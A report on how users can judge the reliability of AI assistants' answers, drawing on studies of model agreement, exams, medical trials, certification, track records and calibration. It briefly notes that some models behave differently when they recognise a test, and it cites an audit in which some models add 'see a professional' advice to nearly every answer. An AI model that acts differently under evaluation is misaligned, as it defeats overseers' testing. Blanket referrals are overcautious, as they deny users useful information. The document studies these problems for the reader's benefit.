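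The format of the question made a large difference. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, and at least one model got each question right. When the same questions came without options, there were 10 (12.7%) that no model got right. With four options, some model in a large group will probably guess the right one. These counts are small, but people seldom give an assistant a list of options, so tests like the Colombian one may understate how often every assistant would get a user's question wrong.

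Chen also found that adding weaker models to a strong one usually lowers accuracy. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder of two tests, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally good, votes among three different models were right 2.7 points more often than votes among three answers from the best one.

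### Asking one model many times

A user with only one assistant can ask it the same question repeatedly and see whether the answer changes. Researchers call the degree of agreement among the answers self-consistency, and developers can use it to calculate a confidence score for each answer. It might seem a good test of whether a model knows something or is guessing, since guesses should vary.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who had put each question to a model 50 times. The questions included graduate-level science problems with four options. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. It gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in 62% of cases,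 and its answer was wrong in 36% of them.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and current models do far better on questions like these, so the 48% is out of date. The underlying problem is less likely to go away, because fifty answers from one model all come from the same training. If that training left the model with a false belief, it can repeat the belief fifty times. Ding also found that some of the consistency came from the model's tendency to favour options for their position on the list. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between errors in repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between errors from different models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, nine answers provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent answers.

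In all twelve of Ding's comparisons, questions with more consistent answers were still more likely to have correct ones. The link was stronger for competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Two wrong calculations are unlikely to produce the same number by chance, so agreement on a number is better evidence of a correct answer than agreement on a multiple-choice option.

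### What disagreement is worth

Correlated errors make agreement between assistants less reassuring, but if two assistants give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one is still wrong, however similar their training. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the models disagree on about one question in ten. On those questions, the better model's chance of being right falls from 95% to 75%, and the weaker one's from 90% to 25%. When the models agree, the better model's chance rises by only about two percentage points.

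The models were much less accurate to begin with on Kohli's sentence pairs, so knowing whether they agreed could help more. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one model dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Knowing whether the models were unanimous would therefore have helped a reader who knew only their average accuracy of 72%. But nine independent judges with that accuracy would have been wrong on about one unanimous answer in 5,000, while these models were wrong on about one in eleven. People who take nine matching answers as proof are probably assuming an error rate closer to one in 5,000.

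A user can also look for disagreement within a single assistant by asking the question in opposite ways. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a user can see this without knowing the right answer. When the researchers used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted, depending on the subject. It missed the rest because both models had consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The woman could ask in one conversation whether the two drugs are safe together and in another whether they are dangerous together, and she should trust neither answer if the assistant says yes both times.

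Her doctor told her to avoid ibuprofen, and the assistant told her that a few days should be fine. If a second assistant agrees with the first, their correlation of 0.44 means that together they count as about 1.4 independent votes, so they don't outvote her doctor two to one. Neither assistant has seen her blood tests. The assistant's answer also covered only a few days, though she asked about a week, and it applied only if her kidneys are healthy. She can ask her doctor whether they are, and whether three days would be safer than seven.

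## Exams, licences and certificates

A patient can't judge her doctor's knowledge of pharmacology, but she knows that a licensing body has examined him and lets him practise. Assistants now get very high marks on the kind of written exam that doctors take. But a medical licence certifies more than an exam result, and a high mark is weaker evidence of competence in a model than in a person.

### What a licence certifies

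To get a licence, doctors answer hundreds of exam questions that examiners choose as a sample of what doctors need to know. They then treat patients for years while senior colleagues watch and correct them. They must refer patients whose problems are beyond their competence, and the licensing body can withdraw their licences if they practise badly.

An exam can test whether a doctor knows which painkillers are risky with lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. It can't show whether the doctor will remember to ask a patient with back pain what other medicines he takes, but a supervisor who sits in on appointments will find out. A doctor's licence covers most of medicine, and he is surely bad at some of it. The duty to refer limits the harm, because he should send those cases to somebody else.

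Assistants also tell people to see a professional, but some do it so often that the advice carries little information. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, checked 855 answers from each of 27 models for this advice. It appeared in 63.5% of answers from Claude Opus 4.5 and 97.7% of those from Grok 4.3. The audit describes such disclosure as "a house style rather than a property of the question". A user of Grok 4.3 therefore learns almost nothing about her case from this advice, whereas a patient whose doctor refers her learns that her case is out of the ordinary.

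### From the exam to the job

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. A driving test has low construct validity if people can pass by learning the examiner's usual route without being able to drive safely in traffic. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. It calls for better reporting standards and includes a checklist for people who build benchmarks.

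Medical exams work reasonably well for people partly because hardly anyone could memorise every practice question, which makes learning medicine the easiest way to pass. It also helps that a student who can diagnose a case on paper can nearly always hold a conversation, and she will notice if a patient is struggling to breathe. She is unlikely to know the rare diseases but not the common ones.

None of this has to be true of a model. It may have seen thousands of similar questions in training, and in a text chat its only information about the user's case is what the user types. Dreyfuss and Raux found with school maths that a model's mistakes needn't fall on the questions people find hard.

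Exam questions also include facts that a doctor would have to find out. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports a study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, in which every model named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But every model failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses, which a doctor needs at the start of a case.

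*MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that most of the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions came from exploiting the options. On 60 difficult cases in which the models and resident doctors had to question the same simulated patient, the doctors got 48% right and the models 27%.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that most American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam. Arizona, which sets a high threshold, requires 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

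The percentile turned out to depend on who else was taking the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, pointed out that the comparison used people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the previous July, and they score much lower than test-takers in general. Against people who sat a recent July exam, GPT-4 came in the 69th percentile, as Tech Brew (2024) reports. Martínez estimated that it would come in the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and the 42nd on essays. The researchers who first worked out GPT-4's percentile reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

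For someone with a legal problem, the gap between the exam and a lawyer's work matters more than the choice of percentile. The essays are probably closer to that work than the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 did worse on the essays. But even an essay question includes the relevant facts, while a real client may leave out a fact that decides the case.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and the best models now score more than 90% on some professional exams, including Manrique and colleagues' Colombian law questions. In a *Nature Medicine* study described in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, while OpenEvidence and UpToDate, two tools made for clinicians, scored 89.6% and 88.4%.

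The general models also beat both tools on questions from practising physicians. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found the reverse, with OpenEvidence ranked first for accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by evaluators who already used it and by those who didn't. Two tests that use doctors' real questions can therefore rank the same products in opposite orders, and a patient can't tell which ranking applies to her.

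### When members of the public used the models

The best evidence on the gap between performance in exams and performance in use is a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

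Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
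| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model chose what to do about as well as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. Sixteen opened with only part of the necessary information, and users added symptoms later in only seven of those. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them.

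Participants also lost correct answers when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Small changes in wording also make "very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room.

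Exam scores did not predict any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam-style questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario succeeded. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants weren't much better predictors. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

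The trial has limits. All three models are now old, and the participants were acting. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or might panic. Communication was also only part of the problem, because even when the models were given the whole scenario, they recommended the right course of action 56.3% of the time.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and human participants. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a study, offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App, of an AI agent that helps people prepare for medical appointments. Users of the agent felt prepared more often than users of an ordinary chatbot, and clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive. But the study did not test whether people made better decisions.

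Smaller tests suggest that some of the old problems remain. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal a danger later. In July 2026 they tested three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on these cases. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, a sore leg later turned out to be a possible blood clot. All three models suggested treatment for a strained muscle, including ibuprofen. In another, a vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped his insulin, but no model's first reply included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines.

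The researchers then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, and none of the 12 runs opened with home-care advice. The demonstration was small, with each case run once per model, but it shows that behaviour can depend heavily on the instructions a company gives a model. Testing the model alone may therefore not show how the company's product behaves.

Exam-style tests can also make an assistant look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's health assistant rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test made the assistant answer with a letter from A to D and kept it from asking questions, which is not how people use it. The objection seems fair, and it applies equally to the exams on which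 models score 97%.

### Three things people call certification

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how a company manages its AI work, whereas an exam score describes how a model did on a set of questions. To get the certificate, the company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, and an outside auditor checks that it does. The auditor does not mark the assistant's answers, so a company could hold the certificate honestly while its assistant gave bad advice about ibuprofen. Like a brand, the certificate is some evidence that the people in charge are careful.

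A regulator can also approve a fixed system for one use, and the evidence for that approval can be much closer to the job. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending ordinary screening to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read them.

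The radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the system cut their reading work by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate of these cancers is a better measure of whether screening protects women than the share caught at screening, since catching more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm.

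The trial tested the AI together with the radiologists, on the kind of women and scans it would be used on, so nobody had to infer from a written exam how it would perform in a clinic. The result doesn't show that the system can read lung scans, but hospitals don't need it for that purpose.

An approval of this kind has to name a version. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested how closely models followed cancer-treatment guidelines. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.158 on the strictest measure, 31% below the 0.230 of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a hospital had approved "Gemini" based on the older result, upgrading would have given it a model that followed the guidelines less closely.

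### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has let an AI system make a medical decision by itself. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began a 12-month pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) puts the number of eligible drugs at 192 and describes further safeguards, including doctors' review of the first 250 patients and automatic escalation.

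Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the state's own results after five months, doctors agreed with the system's recommendations in most cases. Agreement is a weak test when most decisions are easy. If doctors would renew 97 of 100 prescriptions, a program that renewed everything would agree with them 97% of the time and miss all three patients who needed a change. Utah would learn more from how often the system declines to renew a prescription when the patient needs a change.

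The clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether the system should be required to have access to patients' existing health records. Without those records, the system could miss something important, such as a change in kidney function that the patient doesn't mention.

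These limits apply to a system that does one job. General health chatbots face less scrutiny of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration revised its medical software guidance in January 2026, the day before ChatGPT Health launched, but did not directly address consumer health chatbots, according to Digital Health Insights.

### Traffic-light labels

Regulators could instead give every AI product a simple label, like the coloured nutrition scores on European food. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green light, with the colour assigned at random, and others had no label. Pfeuffer told participants that the colour reflected how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy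 AI, but did not explain how the ratings were decided.

Participants trusted products with better colours more, were more willing to use them and would pay more for them. They rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI responded to the colours more strongly.

Pfeuffer concludes that the law should require such labels, because people otherwise assume that an unknown product is middling. She also thinks objective criteria for the colours don't yet exist. That seems the more serious problem, since her participants followed colours that had no basis, and would presumably follow a careless or corrupt label just as readily as a good one. Even an honest label would give a general-purpose assistant one colour for its answers on tax, ibuprofen and everything else.

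### How much testing an approval needs

An inspector would have to do an enormous amount of testing to approve a whole assistant. If a system makes no serious errors in n test cases drawn at random from its real use, the inspector can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a system with a rate of 3/n has only about a 5% chance of getting through n cases without a serious error. To show that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, the inspector needs about 3,000 renewals without a dangerous error.

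Suppose an assistant answers questions in 2,000 equally common subjects. Testing it with 3,000 questions in each subject would take 6 million answers, and experts would have to mark a new set for every new version. The inspector could instead draw 3,000 questions from all the subjects together, but that would measure only the assistant's average accuracy. An assistant that was wrong about everything in one subject and perfect in the rest would still have a 22% chance of passing without an error.

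A general credential would have to cover subjects that nobody tested, and an assistant does not reliably decline questions about them. Approval for one use avoids this problem because it covers a single domain. It also applies to a fixed version of the assistant, and outsiders can see the results and would notice faked ones. If someone keeps a record of failures, the regulator also has a specific approval to withdraw.

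A company could still get approval for part of what its assistant does. It might submit a list of 500 common drug pairs for testing, freeze the version that answers questions about them and mark only those answers as approved. If lisinopril and ibuprofen were on the list, the woman would see the mark on her answer. Someone asking about two rare drugs would not see it, and would know to ask a pharmacist.

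## Track records

A track record builds up as people use a system, whereas an inspection takes place before they rely on it. A woman who asks her assistant about her sore back has the start of a track record if it was right about her tax form earlier. A long record can be excellent evidence about a person or machine that does one job. But an assistant works in thousands of subjects, so it would need a separate record for each, and all of them would start to go out of date when the company changed the model.

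### How outsiders can check an expert

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a statement that only experts can judge today may be one that anybody can judge later. His example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something special.

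Repairs work in a similar way. The owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what would fix it, but she can tell whether it runs after the repair. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine from tens of thousands and the patient recovers. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves can train and vouch for others, so a few good records can support trust in many people. He admits that a novice will only occasionally know the experts' records. A juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

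Huang, in *Track Records*, argues that records can mislead even when everyone can see them and reads them correctly. She supports this with a computer model in which a community of scientists tries to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin, revises her opinion with some random error, and predicts the next toss. The scientists can all see each other's prediction records. In one version of the model they rely only on their own tosses, and in the other they also move towards the opinions of those with the best records.

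Over 600 runs, the scientists who learned from the best performers ended up less accurate on average, and being consulted often was a much less reliable sign of accuracy. Early in a run, some scientists have good records by luck, and their mistaken opinions spread. Once most scientists hold similar opinions, their records no longer distinguish them. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it would take more than 8,000 tosses to reliably tell someone who says 70% from someone who says 72%.

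In Huang's model, scientists became much more accurate when they ignored one another's records for the first 50 tosses before consulting the best performers. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped only modestly. The model is about scientists who influence each other, and Huang warns against reading too much into a simple simulation. But people also form opinions of new assistants from a few early successes and pass those opinions on to friends.

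### Waymo's record

Driverless cars show how good a track record can be when a system does one job and its failures are hard to miss. By the end of June 2026, cars run by the American company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

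An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's overall result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Chance could easily move Waymo's total of roughly 64 crashes by a quarter in either direction, so its true rate was probably between 1.0 and 1.6, still far below the human one.

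The overall figure hides differences between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A San Francisco passenger who had read only the overall result would have expected a crash rate about a third of the human rate, but it was about two-thirds.

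Waymo's record was also little help in predicting what happened on freeways. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway rides and make corrections. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

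Waymo told Sataua that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in a count of crashes. Earlier in 2026, Waymo was comparing its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which have different hazards from freeways. Its record was still good evidence about those streets, where it continued to give more than half a million rides a week. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, so today's cars may differ from the ones that drove many of the miles in that record.

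### How many checks an assistant would need

As with an inspector's tests, if an assistant makes no errors in n random checks, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three). Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 error-free checks in one domain. Covering 1,000 domains takes about 300,000, and a new version of the model needs another 300,000.

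Those 300,000 checks are the minimum, because the calculation assumes the assistant makes no errors. With one error, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 470 checks instead of 300 to reach the same conclusion. Even an assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half of what the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake.

Luck can also make an assistant look better than it is. If its error rate is exactly 1% in all 1,000 domains and it answers 300 questions in each, it will get a perfect score in about 50 of them. Someone who picked those 50 as its strongest domains would make the same mistake as Huang's scientists, who followed the early winners.

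An ordinary user can't come close to these numbers. At the same level of confidence, one correct answer to a tax question rules out only error rates above 95%. If the woman checked one drug answer every day, she would need about ten months to reach 300, and the company would probably have changed the model by then.

### Borrowing evidence from other subjects

One way to manage with fewer checks is to combine the results in one domain with the assistant's results overall. Statisticians call this pooling. A simple version is

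estimated accuracy = (n × observed + k × overall) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of checks in the domain, "observed" is the share the assistant got right, and "overall" is its accuracy across all domains. The overall figure is given the weight of k extra checks. Suppose an assistant gets 16 of 20 drug questions right, its overall accuracy is 93%, and k is 50. The estimate is (16 + 46.5)/70, or about 89%.

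This is often more sensible than taking 80% at face value, since an assistant with a true accuracy of 89% could easily get four questions out of 20 wrong. But the more an assistant's accuracy varies between domains, the less useful evidence from other domains is, and the lower k should be. In the standard statistical model behind the formula, a k of 50 suits an assistant whose accuracy has a standard deviation of only 3.6 percentage points across domains. If the standard deviation is 10 points, k should be about 5.5, and the estimate falls to 83%.

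Pooling hides a weak domain when it is much worse than the rest and has had few checks. Suppose the assistant is right on only 60% of questions about rare drug combinations, and it gets 12 of a tester's 20 questions right. With k at 50, the estimate is 84%, which looks only a little below average. After 200 checks with 120 right answers, the estimate would be 67%. With no checks, the formula gives the overall figure of 93%. A user who trusts an assistant in a new subject because it is generally good is doing the same calculation with n at zero.

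The choice of domains matters too. If the tester files all these questions under "medicine" and most of her sample is about common drugs, even thousands of checks may not reveal the problem.

### What breaks a record

Companies can replace the model behind an assistant without telling users, or route each question to one of several models. Suppose a company sends 70% of questions to a model that is right 95% of the time, and the rest to a cheaper one that is right 80% of the time. The assistant's overall accuracy will be 90.5%, which is not the accuracy of either model. If the company later sends half the questions to the cheaper model, overall accuracy falls to 87.5%, although neither model has changed.

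A new version can also be better on average but worse at something a particular user needs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how reliably models answer when the same question is worded in different ways. It finds that models with nearly equal scores can differ in reliability, and that changing a model can shift what it is able to do. A test with only one wording per question can miss both.

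However, testers can use older models' results to help assess a new version. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method for predicting a new model's benchmark scores from those results and a few of the new model's known scores. For eight models released in early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.5, the typical error was between 6.0 and 12.4 points with one known score and between 0.5 and 3.7 points with ten. This could save a lot of testing, but the method predicts a model's average on a whole benchmark, and a prediction that may be off by 3.7 points can't show that an error rate is below 1%.

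Test questions can leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. If a model has seen 400 of the 1,000 questions in a test and gets all of those right, along with 75% of the rest, it will score 85%, but it would score only 75% on new questions. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, suggest spotting such cases by looking for tasks that are much easier for models than the tasks' features would predict. Goldman's eclipse example avoids the problem because the astronomer makes the prediction before the eclipse happens and so cannot have memorised the result.

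Records that depend on users' complaints can also mislead because users notice some errors much more often than others. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 5% of spreadsheet questions and 10% of medical ones, and that users notice 80% of the spreadsheet errors but only 5% of the medical ones. They will find fault with 4% of the spreadsheet answers and 0.5% of the medical ones. The assistant would then appear to be wrong eight times as often about spreadsheets as about medicine, although it is actually wrong about medicine twice as often.

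Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results in testing may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Profiles of ability

A single accuracy figure also depends on how hard the questions were. Huang notes that a top scientist who works only on very difficult problems may have a worse record than a weaker colleague. The same can happen to an assistant. Suppose assistant A answers 95% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones correctly, while assistant B answers 90% and 60% correctly. If 80% of A's questions are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A's overall accuracy will be 75% and B's 84%, even though A is better at both kinds.

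Separating results by difficulty as well as subject avoids this. The most ambitious attempt is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or attention. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that doesn't need the ability, to a top level of 5 or more. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

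The researchers gave these questions to 15 language models and worked out each one's ability on each scale. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 can answer only about half the questions at level 4. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the demand is 4. A person can therefore see why the model is likely to fail as well as how likely that is.

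Profiles like these show how much a model's performance depends on the difficulty of the task. Microsoft's summary of the work, *ADeLe*, reports that the same model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15% on harder ones. Someone who knew only that the model was "good at reasoning" would badly misjudge its performance on the harder tests.

Later work builds on the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small sets of test questions, which would reduce the testing each new version needs. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds habits to the profile, including ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. This could matter a lot to users, because a model that declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge will mislead them less often than an equally able one that answers anyway.

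### Predicting success on a single question

Zhou and colleagues also used their scales to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability of success than one it gets wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0.5. Using a model's average accuracy as the prediction also scores 0.5, because every question gets the same prediction.

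| Questions | Average AUROC | AUROC for OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks the predictor had seen | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Predictions were worse on unfamiliar material but still clearly better than chance. Two rival predictors based on the text of the questions did as well or nearly as well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, one fell to 0.69 and the other to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The most accurate model, o1, was harder to predict than average on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make the best models fail. All 15 models are now old, and that shortage may be worse for current ones.

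Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure closely matches the two models' AUROC scores on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, so it probably isn't the share of predictions that came true.

Even an AUROC of 0.75 could be useful. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a predictor attaches a warning to the questions it rates as riskiest. At that AUROC, it might flag 50 of the 100 wrong answers and about 150 of the right ones. Answers with a warning would then be right 75% of the time, and those without one about 94% of the time. The warnings would help the user decide which answers to check first, which the overall figure of 90% can't do. She would still miss half the errors if she checked only the flagged answers.

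Other researchers have tried similar methods on AI agents that write software. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, use a formula from exam research:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 1, but only a 12% chance at a difficulty of 4. The researchers estimated each task's difficulty from its description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. On two benchmarks that the predictor had not seen, their best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.57 and 0.64 when they used only each model's average success rate. The method can't make predictions for a new model, so somebody has to test each one first. An assistant's users also have no correct solution to give the predictor.

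Krsteski and Meyer show that a high AUROC can be misleading when it combines results from many agents and benchmarks. Across 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.72, because some agents are better than others. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced 0.81, although this doesn't distinguish hard tasks from easy ones within a benchmark. When they used task features to predict difficulty within a benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 if the predictor had data on other tasks from that benchmark, and 0.23 if it didn't.

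This criticism applies only partly to Zhou and colleagues. They calculated a separate AUROC for each model, so differences between models could not have raised their scores, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks may have.

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether predictors can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), predictors that followed an agent's work step by step scored between 0.73 and 0.75 across all tasks. They scored only 0.50 to 0.54, hardly better than chance, when comparing successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, because they had mostly learned to recognise hard tasks.

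*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports a similar result. When several models tried to fix the same software problem, the model's identity predicted an attempt's outcome with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for predictors that followed the work. Once the researchers controlled for the model and the difficulty of the problem, those predictors added nothing measurable.

These studies covered coding agents, and short answers about medicine might be easier or harder to predict. If the findings also hold for medical answers, the woman could learn from a predictor that her assistant often goes wrong on questions about two drugs and a possible kidney problem. To find out whether this particular answer is wrong, she would still need evidence about the answer itself, such as the model's confidence in it or a direct check.

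## Confidence stated for each answer

An assistant has the same name on every answer, but it can be 95% sure of one and 60% sure of the next. If it stated that figure, the woman asking about ibuprofen could learn something about her own answer that she can't learn from a brand or a licence, but only if the model is right more often when it is more sure.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gives an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which dates from 1950:

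Brier score = the average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose an assistant gives five answers at 80% and gets four right. Each right answer adds 0.04 and the wrong one adds 0.64, so the average is 0.16. If it had claimed either 100% or 60% for all five, the average would have been 0.20. No other single figure would have given a better score than 80%. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

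The score also rewards telling good answers from bad ones. A second assistant, also right 80% of the time, might state 95% confidence on half its answers and 65% on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. Its Brier score would be 0.1375. Both assistants are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a reader decide which answers to check.

### Where the number comes from

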